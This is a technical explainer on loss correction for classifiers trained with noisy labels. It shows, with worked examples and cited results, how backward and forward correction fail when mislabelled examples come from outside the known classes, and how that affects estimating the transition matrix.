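# Why loss correction breaks down when training labels are corrupted from outside the class set

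## How loss correction works when every true class is known

A classifier learns from examples that pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label naming its class. In a large dataset some labels are wrong, and researchers call these errors label noise. They lower accuracy because a large neural network can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. One family of remedies, loss correction, leaves the labels unchanged and adjusts the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, using the probabilities that annotators record one class as another. Under the right conditions, training on the noisy labels then leads to the classifier that clean labels would have given.

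Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard versions of loss correction in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extending a two-class method of Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) to many classes and to deep networks. The approach is still widely used, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build directly on it in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*. One easily overlooked condition is that every mislabelled example must truly belong to one of the classes the classifier is learning.

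### Wrong labels from inside and outside the class set

*Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains the condition with a dataset that has only two classes, jasmine (the plant) and cat (the animal). An image can fall into one of six cases.

| What the image shows | Recorded as "jasmine" | Recorded as "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Jasmine | clean | closed-set noise |
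| A cat | closed-set noise | clean |
| Anything else | open-set noise | open-set noise |

The known classes are the ones the classifier trains to tell apart, here jasmine and cat. Closed-set noise is a wrong label on an example from a known class, such as a cat labeled jasmine. Open-set noise is a known-class label on an outside example, which belongs to none of the known classes, so neither available label would be right. Wang and colleagues give a map of a zoo and a cartoon character as examples.

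Image search produces all of these. A researcher searches for the name of a class, downloads the results, and gives each image that class as its label without checking it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, collected 2.4 million training images this way from Google and Flickr, for 1,000 classes. Those classes include two kinds of crane, the bird and the lifting machine. Searching for "crane" alone would have put machines in the bird class and birds in the machine class, which is closed-set noise. Li and colleagues avoided this by searching for "crane bird" and "crane truck" instead. "Jasmine" is also ambiguous, and Wang and colleagues report that a Google search for it returns a plant or a cartoon character. In a dataset of jasmine and cats, the cartoon images would be open-set noise because they belong to neither class. The list of classes therefore determines which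 kind of noise an ambiguous search word produces.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the search produced wrong labels. They drew 200 images per class and asked three paid annotators whether each image's label was correct. No annotator confirmed the label for about 20% of the images, and at least two confirmed it for 66%. Results varied widely by class. For "tractor", 199 of the 200 images passed, while for "lighter", whose search words include "light", only 24 did. These votes can't be used to separate closed-set from open-set noise. Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, sorted samples from 50 of the classes by hand and found about 24% open-set noise and 5% closed-set noise.

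### From true classes to recorded labels

Loss correction needs a little notation. Suppose there are c known classes. For an input x, the last layer of the network produces c scores, h₁, h₂ and so on. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

qᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(hₖ)

The vector q contains the model's estimated probability for each class. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is −log qⱼ for an example with label j. It is zero when qⱼ is one and grows without limit as qⱼ falls towards zero. The losses for all c possible labels form a vector ℓ(q), whose jth entry is −log qⱼ.

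Two true distributions stand behind the data. The clean posterior p holds the probability of each true class given the input. The noisy posterior r holds the probability of each recorded label given the input. Connecting them is the transition matrix T, a table with c rows and c columns in which Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i ends up with recorded label j. Each row sums to one. An input gets label j if its true class is i and the annotator writes j for that class, so summing over the possible true classes gives

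rⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ, or in matrix form r = Tᵀp.

In words, the noisy posterior equals T transposed times the clean posterior. (Some authors give the true classes the columns instead of the rows, and then write the same equation without the transpose. Mixing up the two conventions in code is an easy mistake.)

Suppose annotators record 20% of jasmine images as cat and 10% of cat images as jasmine. The rows of T are then (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). For a blurred picture that shows jasmine with probability 0.55 and a cat with probability 0.45, the equation gives r = (0.485, 0.515). The label is therefore more likely to be "cat", even though the picture is more likely to show jasmine.

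Plain cross-entropy, which trains on the recorded labels without correction, goes wrong here. Its average over those labels is smallest when q equals r, so with enough data the network learns to predict the recorded labels, mistakes included, and would answer "cat" on the blurred picture.

Symmetric noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, does less direct damage. The largest entry of r stays in the same place as the largest entry of p, as long as the noise is not overwhelming. Patrini and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that a network with high capacity and enough samples should in principle need no correction for such noise. They argue for correcting anyway because real training sets are finite and it should help to optimise the quantity of interest directly. The case for correction is much stronger when labels flip mostly from one class to a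 particular similar class, since the largest entries of r and p can then fall on different classes.

### Backward correction

The average loss that training can measure is rᵀℓ(q), taken over recorded labels. The one a trainer would like to measure is pᵀℓ(q), taken over true classes. Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T, and so replaces ℓ(q) with T⁻¹ℓ(q). Patrini and colleagues' first theorem states that the result is unbiased: for every input and every prediction, the average of the corrected loss over the recorded labels equals the average of the ordinary loss over the true classes. The proof takes one line. Because r = Tᵀp, it follows that rᵀ = pᵀT, and so

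rᵀT⁻¹ℓ(q) = pᵀT T⁻¹ℓ(q) = pᵀℓ(q).

For a single training example with recorded label j, the corrected loss is the jth entry of T⁻¹ℓ(q). That entry is a weighted sum of the losses for all c labels, and the weights are those in row j of the inverse. With two classes one can write it out by hand. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) does so, and credits the formula to Natarajan and colleagues. With the jasmine and cat rates above, an image recorded as jasmine has the loss

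(0.9 × loss for "jasmine" − 0.2 × loss for "cat") / 0.7.

The subtraction removes the expected contribution of cat images labeled "jasmine". As a result, the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out in a more general treatment of the same idea.

### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the loss function alone and changes the prediction that goes into it. The model's output q is meant to describe the true class. Multiplying it by Tᵀ gives the distribution of recorded labels that one should see if q were right, and training compares that distribution with the label actually recorded:

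forward loss for recorded label j = −log (Tᵀq)ⱼ

At test time the trainer drops T and uses q.

Forward correction works because cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its average over labels drawn from a distribution r is smallest when the prediction equals r. Forward correction compares the labels with Tᵀq, so the average loss is smallest when Tᵀq = r. Since r = Tᵀp, if T is invertible this happens only when q = p, the clean posterior. Patrini and colleagues prove this in their second theorem. Training with forward correction doesn't require inverting T explicitly.

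The guarantee for forward correction is weaker than the one for backward correction, as Patrini and colleagues say. Backward correction reproduces the clean loss on average at every prediction, whereas forward correction only preserves which prediction minimises it. The minimum value and the shape of the loss around it both differ. This can matter when a network is too limited to represent p exactly, because the best prediction it can reach under forward correction may not be the one that clean labels would favour, as it still is under backward correction. Later papers do not always make this distinction. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021), for example, cites both theorems as showing that the corrected loss equals the clean loss in expectation, which the theorem for forward correction does not establish.

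The gradient gives a clearer picture of what forward correction does to one example. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, derive it in full. Under plain cross-entropy, the gradient for the score of class k is qₖ minus a target, where the target is one for the recorded label and zero for every other class. Under forward correction the target becomes

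sₖ = Tₖⱼqₖ / Σᵢ Tᵢⱼqᵢ.

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that the true class is k, given that the annotator wrote j and the model's current prediction. So the recorded label is evidence about the true class, and T determines how strong that evidence is.

### An example with ten classes

With ten known classes and 40% symmetric noise, an image keeps its correct label with probability 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is split evenly among the nine wrong labels. The transition matrix T has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4/9, about 0.044, everywhere else. Its inverse has 1.72 on the diagonal and −0.08 everywhere else. Each row of the inverse still sums to one, since 1.72 − 9 × 0.08 = 1.

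Now consider a picture that is certainly a cat, and a model that gives "cat" probability 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. The ordinary loss is 0.09 for the label "cat" and 4.61 for any other label. If the annotator recorded "cat", the backward-corrected loss is

1.72 × 0.09 − 0.08 × 9 × 4.61 = −3.15.

If the annotator recorded "dog", it is

1.72 × 4.61 − 0.08 × (0.09 + 8 × 4.61) = 4.97.

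Both values are far from the clean loss of 0.09. But the first occurs 60% of the time and the second occurs 40% of the time, across all the wrong labels, so their average is 0.6 × (−3.15) + 0.4 × 4.97 ≈ 0.09.

This happens whatever the model predicts, because the weights average to 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. When the true class is "cat", the loss for "cat" has weight 1.72 if the label is right and −0.08 if it is wrong, which averages to 0.6 × 1.72 − 0.4 × 0.08 = 1. The loss for "dog" has weight −0.08 if the label is "cat", 1.72 if it is "dog", and −0.08 if it is one of the other eight classes, which averages to −0.048 + 0.076 − 0.028 = 0.

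The cancellation depends on labels flipping at the rates in T. If annotators had labelled every cat correctly but the trainer still corrected for 40% noise, the average loss for this picture would be −3.15, because there would be no flipped labels to offset it, and it would fall further as the model became more confident.

The same example shows which predictions each loss favors. Unlike the confident model, a hedging model gives "cat" only 0.6 and each other class 0.044, which is exactly the noisy posterior. The average losses of the two models are as follows.

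| Average loss on the cat picture | Confident model (0.91 on "cat") | Hedging model (0.60 on "cat") |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the true class | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Plain cross-entropy on recorded labels | 1.90 | 1.55 |
| Backward correction | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Forward correction | 1.56 | 1.65 |

Plain cross-entropy gives the hedging model the lower loss, and both corrections reverse that order. Backward correction matches the clean values exactly, while forward correction preserves only their order, with a much narrower gap. The lowest average loss that forward correction can reach on this picture is 1.55, at q = p, where the clean loss would be zero.

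For one image wrongly labelled "dog", a confident model gives that class a probability of 0.01. Plain cross-entropy sets a target of 1 for "dog", which produces a large gradient. Forward correction produces a much smaller one because its targets are 0.12 for "dog" and 0.81 for "cat". Given the model's predictions, the image is more likely to be a mislabelled cat than a correctly labelled dog. Early in training, when q is uniform, the target is 0.6 for the recorded label and 0.044 for each other class. The recorded label therefore carries most of the weight at the start, and less later if the model comes to assign it a low probability.

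Label smoothing is a common technique that takes a little weight off the recorded label and shares it equally among all the classes, which lowers the model's confidence in the labels. *To Smooth or Not?* shows that under symmetric noise, loss correction corresponds to smoothing at a negative rate. In this example the rate is −0.8, which gives the weights 1.72 and −0.08. Backward correction gives the recorded label a weight above 1 and the other classes negative weights, to compensate for the smoothing that the noise has already caused.

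The weights grow quickly with the noise. At 80% symmetric noise, the inverse has 8.2 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere. The corrected loss is still right on average, but it varies more from example to example, so it takes more data to average out the variation.

### Results on closed-set noise

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections mostly by corrupting the labels of clean datasets themselves, so they knew T exactly. In their asymmetric tests, they flipped labels between classes that could plausibly be confused. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, some trucks were labelled as automobiles, birds as aeroplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs, and dogs as cats. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the flips included 2 to 7 and 3 to 8. On CIFAR-100, labels in each of the 100 classes were flipped to a neighbouring class in the same broad group. They also used IMDB, a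 set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The table gives test accuracy in per cent under the heaviest asymmetric noise, which flipped 60% of the labels in each affected image class and 40% in one of the two review classes.

| Dataset | Plain cross-entropy, no added noise | Plain cross-entropy | Backward, known T | Forward, known T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
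| CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
| IMDB (word embeddings) | 86.7 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |

With the true matrix T, forward correction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on the three image datasets, even on CIFAR-100, where most labels in every class were wrong. Patrini and colleagues ran each CIFAR experiment only once, but gaps of 30 to 50 points are far too large to be due to chance. When they had to estimate T from the noisy data, much of the gain disappeared, and on CIFAR-100 all of it did.

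Backward correction was less dependable. At 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 it scored 83.0%, below the 86.6% of plain cross-entropy, while forward correction scored 87.7%. The theorems don't explain this, since both methods are optimal given infinite data. Patrini and colleagues suspected that the cause was optimisation, because the weights in the inverse can differ by orders of magnitude, whereas forward correction always compares one probability distribution with a label. Feng and colleagues pointed out that negative weights leave the loss with no lower limit. In the ten-class example, a network that memorises its training labels can push the probability of every other class towards zero. The loss for each of those classes then grows without limit, and its weight of −0.08 makes the total loss fall without limit. With infinite data, mislabelled copies of the same picture would prevent this,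 but a real training set usually has each picture only once. *SIGUA* (2018) traces overfitting in flexible networks to these negative values and proposes a version of backward correction that keeps the loss from going below zero.

The gains were smaller on real label noise. Clothing1M has a million web images of clothes in 14 classes, plus a smaller set checked by people. Patrini and colleagues estimated T from 50,000 checked images and trained on the noisy million. Plain cross-entropy reached 68.9% accuracy, backward correction 69.1% and forward correction 69.8%. Further training on the checked images raised the forward-corrected network to 80.4%, ahead of the previous best of 78.2%, but most of the increase from 69.8% came from the clean labels.

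The main qualification since then has come from work on finite data. When Feng and colleagues gave forward correction the exact matrix and trained for longer, accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of a network without correction. They attribute this to memorisation. When each picture appears once, the network minimises the forward loss on it by putting all probability on the true class most likely to produce the recorded label, which is the class with the largest entry in that label's column of T. Under symmetric noise, this class is the recorded label itself, so the network reaches the same solution as it would with plain cross-entropy.

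In *Label Noise*, Toner and Storkey (2023) quantify how far memorising the labels can lower the forward loss. With two classes and 40% symmetric noise, a model that predicted every input's true class with certainty, but had not seen the labels, would have an average forward loss of 0.673. A model that memorises the labels can reach 0.511, so any training loss below 0.673 is a sign of overfitting. The same calculation gives a much wider gap in the ten-class example, from 1.55 down to 0.51. Toner and Storkey propose setting a floor near the higher value and reversing the direction of training whenever the loss on a batch falls below it.

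How much accuracy is lost this way depends on the training recipe. On CIFAR-10 with known T, Zhang and colleagues measured 89.1% for forward correction at 50% symmetric noise and 68.4% at 80%, after 200 epochs (passes through the data). Stopping early raised these to 90.0% and 72.0%, and a loss floor of the kind Toner and Storkey propose raised them to 90.4% and 71.7%. Feng and colleagues report only 79.8% and 63.3% for forward correction, barely above plain cross-entropy in the same comparison. When they mixed pairs of images during training and trained only a final linear layer, on top of a frozen network pretrained without labels, accuracy at 80% noise rose to 85.6%. The same recipe reached only 61.9% on Clothing1M. With a good estimate of T, forward correction should still help on closed-set noise, provided that something else in the training keeps the network from memorising the wrong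 labels.

### What the proofs require

Memorisation is a problem of too little data and does not invalidate the theorems. But more data does not help when one of the theorems' assumptions fails.

The trainer has to know T, but in most applications it is unknown. In that case, Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the outputs of a first network trained on the recorded labels, though their table shows lower accuracy with the estimated T than with the true one.

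T also has to be invertible, so no two true classes can have the same distribution of labels. If annotators call half of all cats dogs and half of all dogs cats, the cat and dog rows of T are identical, and no calculation can separate the two classes. Ten-class symmetric noise also makes T non-invertible at 90%, where every label is equally likely for every class. Heavier noise is sometimes easier to undo. In the CIFAR-10 test at 60%, most cats were labeled "dog" and most dogs "cat", but T was still invertible. When T is close to non-invertible, its inverse has enormous entries. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming slightly less noise than was measured.

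Loss correction assumes that, given the true class, label flips do not depend on the input. A single matrix has one row for cats, so it applies the same flip probabilities to sharp and blurred photographs. This assumption rarely holds exactly, and Toner and Storkey note that an annotator may well make fewer mistakes on clear specimens than on doubtful ones. Patrini and colleagues call their model an approximation, most useful where the classes are hard to tell apart, as with dog breeds or narrow categories of clothing. Feng and colleagues relax the assumption in theory by letting T vary with the input, so that r = Tᵀp holds separately at each x. However, such a matrix cannot in general be learned from noisy labels alone without further assumptions.

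Finally, the true class must be one of the c known classes. Patrini and colleagues build this condition into their notation, by defining c possible labels and a square table T, rather than listing it with the others. Feng and colleagues keep it even in their more flexible version, and Wang and colleagues observe that loss-correction methods implicitly rely on it. Both proofs use it in the step from r to Tᵀp, which treats every recorded label as a known class that may have been flipped. This covers a cat recorded as jasmine but not the map of the zoo, whose true class has no entry in p and no row in T.

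## What the corrected loss teaches on an outside example

The zoo map is still in the training set with a label, so it still contributes to the corrected loss. *SimT* (2022), which deals with wrong labels in image segmentation, calls loss correction vulnerable for this reason. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Extended T*, add that the resulting solutions are biased. The definitions given so far are enough to work out how large this bias is and which class it favours. To separate it from other problems, assume that the trainer has unlimited data and knows T exactly for the known classes. (In practice, outside examples also distort the estimate of T.)

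### Where the two proofs fail

Let u be the probability that an input belongs to none of the known classes. The clean posterior p still has c entries, one for each known class, but they now sum to 1 − u. Outside inputs receive known-class labels too, and the outside row T° holds the probability of each. The noisy posterior therefore gains a term:

r = Tᵀp + u(T°)ᵀ

Backward correction averages T⁻¹ℓ(q) over the recorded labels. With the new r, that average is

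rᵀT⁻¹ℓ(q) = pᵀℓ(q) + u T°T⁻¹ℓ(q).

The trainer wants only the first term on the right, which is the clean loss on the known classes. Patrini and colleagues begin their proof by using the rows of T to replace the average over recorded labels with an average over true classes. That step fails here because some of the labels came from T° instead. The rest of the proof, where T and its inverse cancel, still works for the known classes.

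The proof for forward correction holds until its last line. Cross-entropy is still a proper loss, so the best prediction is still the one for which Tᵀq = r, if there is one. But solving that equation no longer gives p. It gives

q = p + u(T°T⁻¹)ᵀ.

For an input that is certainly outside, p is zero and u is one. Both corrections then have the same training target, the row vector

t = T°T⁻¹.

This vector is the mixture of known classes that would have produced the labels in T°. For a picture of a cat, the same calculation recovers the true class. For a zoo map, it returns a mixture of jasmine and cats, even though the map belongs to neither class.

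### Two classes

Suppose annotators never mislabel jasmine but record 40% of cats as jasmine. The rows of T are (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), and the rows of its inverse are (1, 0) and (−0.67, 1.67). If annotators split the outside images evenly between the two labels, T° is (0.5, 0.5) and the target is

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.67, 1.67) = (0.17, 0.83).

Plain cross-entropy would train the network to answer 50% jasmine and 50% cat on these images, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance. Both corrections train it to answer 17% jasmine and 83% cat. Under T, only cats can receive the label "cat", and only 60% of them do, so if half of a group of images carry that label, 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the group must be cats.

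Now suppose annotators label 70% of the outside images "cat", so T° is (0.3, 0.7). By the same reasoning, 117% of the images would have to be cats, and the target is (−0.17, 1.17). The target's entries always sum to one, but it isn't a probability distribution here because one entry is negative, and the two corrections now behave differently.

Under forward correction, the network moves towards 100% cat, where the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.63. Under backward correction, the average loss on these images is 1.17 times the loss for "cat" minus 0.17 times the loss for "jasmine". Unlike with closed-set noise, this average falls without limit as the model's probability for jasmine approaches zero, so more data doesn't help.

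The target is a proper set of probabilities only when T° is a mixture of the rows of T. In this example, that happens only if annotators label at most 60% of the outside images "cat".

How annotators treat the known classes can matter more than how they treat the outside images. In *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, Feng, Sebe and colleagues (2025) describe an input that belongs to known class 0 with probability 0.1, to known class 1 with probability 0.2 and to an outside class with probability 0.7. Annotators spread their labels for the outside class evenly across the known classes. The researchers pair this input with two matrices to show that the same amount of noise can produce different noisy posteriors. When the target formula is applied to both matrices, the resulting targets differ much more than the posteriors do.

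| Rows of T for classes 0 and 1 | Noisy posterior | Target t for the outside part | Target for the whole input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) |

In each matrix, one known class also has its labels split evenly, so they look exactly like the outside class's labels. The correction assigns the whole 70% to that known class. Class 1 is the more likely of the two known classes, so the first matrix leads to a confident wrong answer.

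### When correction does no extra harm on average

When the noise is symmetric and outside images receive each label equally often, correction changes nothing on average. In the ten-class example with 40% noise, the inverse has 1.72 on the diagonal and −0.08 elsewhere. If each label has probability 0.1 on an outside image, the average weight on any class is 0.1 × 1.72 − 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.1. The average target is therefore even across the ten classes, as it is under plain cross-entropy.

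More generally, the corrected target equals T° whenever T°T = T°, that is, whenever applying the noise T to the outside labels would leave their proportions unchanged. An even spread of labels across the classes satisfies this for any symmetric T. In the jasmine and cat example, only an outside row of (1, 0) does, so annotators would have to label every outside image "jasmine".

A small departure from an even spread breaks the equality, especially when the noise among the known classes is heavy. Suppose annotators favour "cat" for outside images and spread the remaining labels evenly over the other nine classes. The table gives the target for "cat".

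| Share of outside images labelled "cat" | Plain cross-entropy | Corrected, 40% symmetric noise | Corrected, 80% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.90 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 4.60 |

At 80% noise, annotators label only 20% of actual cats "cat". A group of outside images that gets the label "cat" 20% of the time has the same label distribution as a group of cats, so the corrected loss teaches the model to be certain that they are cats. When the target exceeds one, the result is the same as in the two-class case. With forward correction, the model's prediction stops at certainty, while the backward-corrected loss falls without limit.

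Search engines and annotators are unlikely to spread their mistakes evenly, since they will label a leopard "cat" far more often than "truck". The harmless case therefore arises mainly in experiments where researchers insert outside images at random and correct with a symmetric matrix. A good result in such an experiment is weak evidence of how well the correction handles hard open-set noise, where outside images get the label of the class they most resemble.

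### Backward correction amplifies a single wrong label

So far the targets have been averages over many labels. But training works on one example at a time, and there may be no similar image with a different label to balance a zoo map labelled "cat". In the ten-class example with 40% noise, the map's backward-corrected loss is 1.72 times the loss for "cat" minus 0.08 times the loss for each of the other nine classes.

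The weights in each row of the inverse sum to one, so the gradient for each class's score is the model's probability for that class minus the class's weight. The weights therefore act as targets. On this map the target is 1.72 for "cat" and −0.08 for each other class, and no probability can reach either value. Under plain cross-entropy the gradient on an example shrinks as the model learns its label, but under backward correction the gradient for the "cat" score keeps a magnitude of at least 0.72 however confident the model becomes.

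The table compares how strongly one training step raises the score of the recorded label, depending on the probability the model already gives it.

| Model's probability for the recorded label | Plain cross-entropy | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

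The loss on the map keeps falling too. If the model gives each of the other nine classes a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is −4.96. At one in a million, it is −9.95.

Evidence from closed-set noise suggests that this matters in practice. In *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021) tested backward correction on complementary labels, which name a class that the example does not belong to. This is an extreme form of label noise because every label is wrong, but T is known and invertible. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network reached 28.9% accuracy. Adding a penalty on large scores, which gives the loss a lower bound and keeps it proper, raised accuracy to 49.7%. For a linear model on MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy only from 81.5% to 83.8%. They explain that complex models can fit an unbounded loss more easily and so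 are harmed more by it.

Those tests included no outside examples, so they show only the harm caused by an unbounded loss. The same penalty would also bound the loss on outside images from below, but it would not give those images a correct target.

### Forward correction damps implausible labels

Forward correction has the opposite effect on a single example, because its target depends on the model's current prediction. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025), a paper on satellite and aerial images with labels from several sources, describes loss correction as implicitly weighting each example's gradient.

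For symmetric noise, the weighting is a single number. Write q for the probability that the model gives the recorded label. In the ten-class example, forward correction multiplies the whole gradient of plain cross-entropy by

0.556q / (0.556q + 0.044),

where 0.556 is the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of T. At q = 0.01 the factor is 0.11, so a label that the model finds implausible has about a ninth of its usual influence. At q = 0.9 the factor is 0.92, and the correction makes almost no difference.

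Forward correction gives some protection against outside examples, even though its derivation does not account for them. If the network has learned what cats look like and gives a zoo map almost no chance of being one, the label "cat" on that map does little damage. Backward correction lacks this protection because its weights do not depend on the prediction.

But the protection is weakest when the label is plausible. The model may already give a leopard labelled "cat" a 0.9 probability of being a cat, in which case the label counts almost in full. Early in training, when the model gives every class a probability of 0.1, the factor is 0.56 for all examples, whether or not their labels are correct. The damping also affects correctly labelled images that are hard for the model to classify. And if the network starts to memorise the map's label, q and the factor both rise, and the damping mostly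 disappears.

With an asymmetric matrix, forward correction also changes the direction of the gradient. The jasmine and cat example shows this when outside images are labelled evenly and the model starts at 50% for each class. An image labelled "cat" has a target of 100% cat, because annotators never give that label to jasmine. An image labelled "jasmine" has a target of 71% jasmine and 29% cat, because it might be a mislabelled cat. The two labels are equally common, so the average target is 64% cat, which pulls the model towards "cat". The model keeps moving until it predicts 83% cat, where the average target equals the prediction. Damping individual labels therefore doesn't prevent the biased target, and in this example the damping leads training to that target.

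If the network memorises each example instead, the outcome depends on the largest entry in the column of T for the recorded label. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a three-class matrix in which that column maps the label "dog" to the class "bird". For known classes, they count both the cases where memorisation helps, by mapping a wrong label back to the true class, and those where it hurts, by mapping a correct label to the wrong class. For an outside image, memorisation can only hurt, because every class the mapping can return is wrong.

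### How the harm reaches the known classes

What a jasmine and cat classifier answers for a zoo map may not matter, since it is usually tested only on jasmine and cats. *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, for example, defines its classification error over the known classes only. Under the assumptions of the two theorems, a wrong answer for an input that is certainly outside those classes does not affect this error. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, each input has its own target, so a wrong target for the map leaves the targets for cat photographs unchanged.

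It does not hold for inputs that could be either known or outside, such as a blurred thumbnail or a plant that resembles jasmine. For these, the target is p plus u times t, so the error from the outside part is added to p, the answer that matters. The next table uses the same two-class matrix and evenly labelled outside images.

| Probability of jasmine / cat / outside | Target under plain cross-entropy (jasmine / cat) | Target under either correction (jasmine / cat) | Likelier known class |
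|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 70% / 0% | 58% / 42% | 30% / 70% | cat |
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 68% / 32% | 47% / 53% | jasmine |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 17% / 83% | neither |

Correction fixes a wrong answer in the first row, but in the second it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, even though jasmine is twice as likely as cat. With this matrix, correction overturns any lead jasmine has over cat that is smaller than two thirds of the outside probability. Whether correction helps overall depends on how many inputs of each kind the dataset contains.

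Real networks also share features across all inputs. The same layers process zoo maps and photographs of jasmine, so a training step on one changes the output for the other. Wang and colleagues make this point about CIFAR-10 training sets that contain images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Changing a house number's label to another CIFAR-10 class leaves the label just as wrong, and the image still harms the features the network learns.

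A rough calculation shows how a biased target could spread this way. Suppose many outside images contain printed text, and the network learns to assign "cat" a probability of 83% when text is present. The odds are about five to one, so the score for "cat" is higher than the score for "jasmine" by log 5, or 1.61. The last layer computes scores by adding up weighted features. If a photograph of jasmine next to a plant label contains the text feature at half strength, the feature shifts the difference by 0.80 in favour of "cat". This would lower the probability of "jasmine" from 60% to about 40%. Under plain cross-entropy, the target on the outside images is 50/50, so text would favour neither class. Enough correctly labelled photographs of jasmine with text would counteract the effect, but a training set may have few of these.

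A network with limited capacity cannot fit every input separately, so it has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others. Forward correction limits this trade because its loss is bounded below. Under backward correction, the loss on a group of outside images can fall without limit if the group's target has a negative entry. The network can then lower its total loss by becoming ever more certain about those images, even if accuracy on the known classes suffers.

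Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, argue that outside images with random labels can also help training, by taking up capacity the network would otherwise use to memorise closed-set noise. In their experiments, the network fitted wrong labels in the original training set more slowly when they added more of these images. Their method gives each outside image a new random label on every pass through the data. The labels average out to an even target across the classes, so the network learns to be unsure about these images.

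That benefit depends on the even target. Random labels produce an even target under plain cross-entropy and under correction with a symmetric matrix, but with the jasmine and cat matrix they would produce a target of 83% cat. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem when they combine their method with forward correction, because they add the outside images themselves and leave the loss on those images uncorrected. A trainer who doesn't know which images are outside can't do this.

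Their results also suggest that resemblance matters. Outside images blended with images from the known classes helped less than outside images alone. They caution that they only studied labels that were independent of the image, and that results may differ when an outside image resembles the class it is labelled as. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (2023) observes that networks merge some outside classes with similar known classes during training, and deliberately adds some of these look-alikes to the known class to improve its features. A leopard labelled "cat" may thus teach the network something useful about cats, while also broadening what it counts as a cat.

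This effect appears when the classifier receives outside inputs after training. *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* (2025) studies that setting, with outside images in both the training and the test data. *Unveiling Open-set Noise* recommends testing whether a classifier can recognise outside inputs, as well as measuring its accuracy on known classes. Its test uses the model's highest class probability, assuming that a model is less confident about outside inputs. In the jasmine and cat example, the highest probability in the target for evenly labelled outside images is 0.50 under plain cross-entropy and 0.83 under correction. A corrected classifier could therefore keep its accuracy on jasmine and cats but become worse at recognising that a zoo map is neither.

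## Estimating flip rates from data that contains outside examples

Outside examples get biased targets even when the trainer knows T exactly. In practice the trainer has to estimate T from the noisy data, and this can go wrong in two separate ways. The estimate can omit the outside row T°, because a c-by-c table has no place for it. It can also include a spurious flip rate, which is an estimated probability of confusion between two known classes that annotators never confuse.

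No method that estimates a c-by-c matrix can supply the missing row, however much data it has. Xia and colleagues point out that such a matrix contains no information about outside classes. A trainer also cannot work out T° from T, because T would be the same whether annotators spread outside images evenly over the labels or called all of them "cat".

Spurious flip rates depend on the estimator, and small errors in T can matter. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example in which a change to two entries, amounting to about 2% of the matrix's total, changes which class is most likely. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested VolMinNet, an estimator that needs no anchor points, under symmetric noise. Accuracy was usually higher when the estimation error was smaller, and above 50% noise the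 error grew and accuracy dropped.

### Reading T from anchor points

The standard estimator, from Patrini and colleagues, needs only the noisy data:

1. Train a network on the recorded labels with plain cross-entropy, so that its output approximates the noisy posterior.
2. For each known class i, find the image to which the network gives the highest probability of label i.
3. Copy the network's whole output for that image into row i of T.

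This works if the image in step 2 is an anchor point, an input that certainly belongs to class i. Its noisy posterior is then row i of T. Patrini and colleagues prove that the method recovers T exactly when every class has an anchor point and the network models the noisy posterior accurately. They consider the second condition harder to justify.

Now suppose the chosen image belongs to class i with probability 1 − v and is an outside image with probability v. Step 3 then gives

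estimated row i = (1 − v)Tᵢ + vT°.

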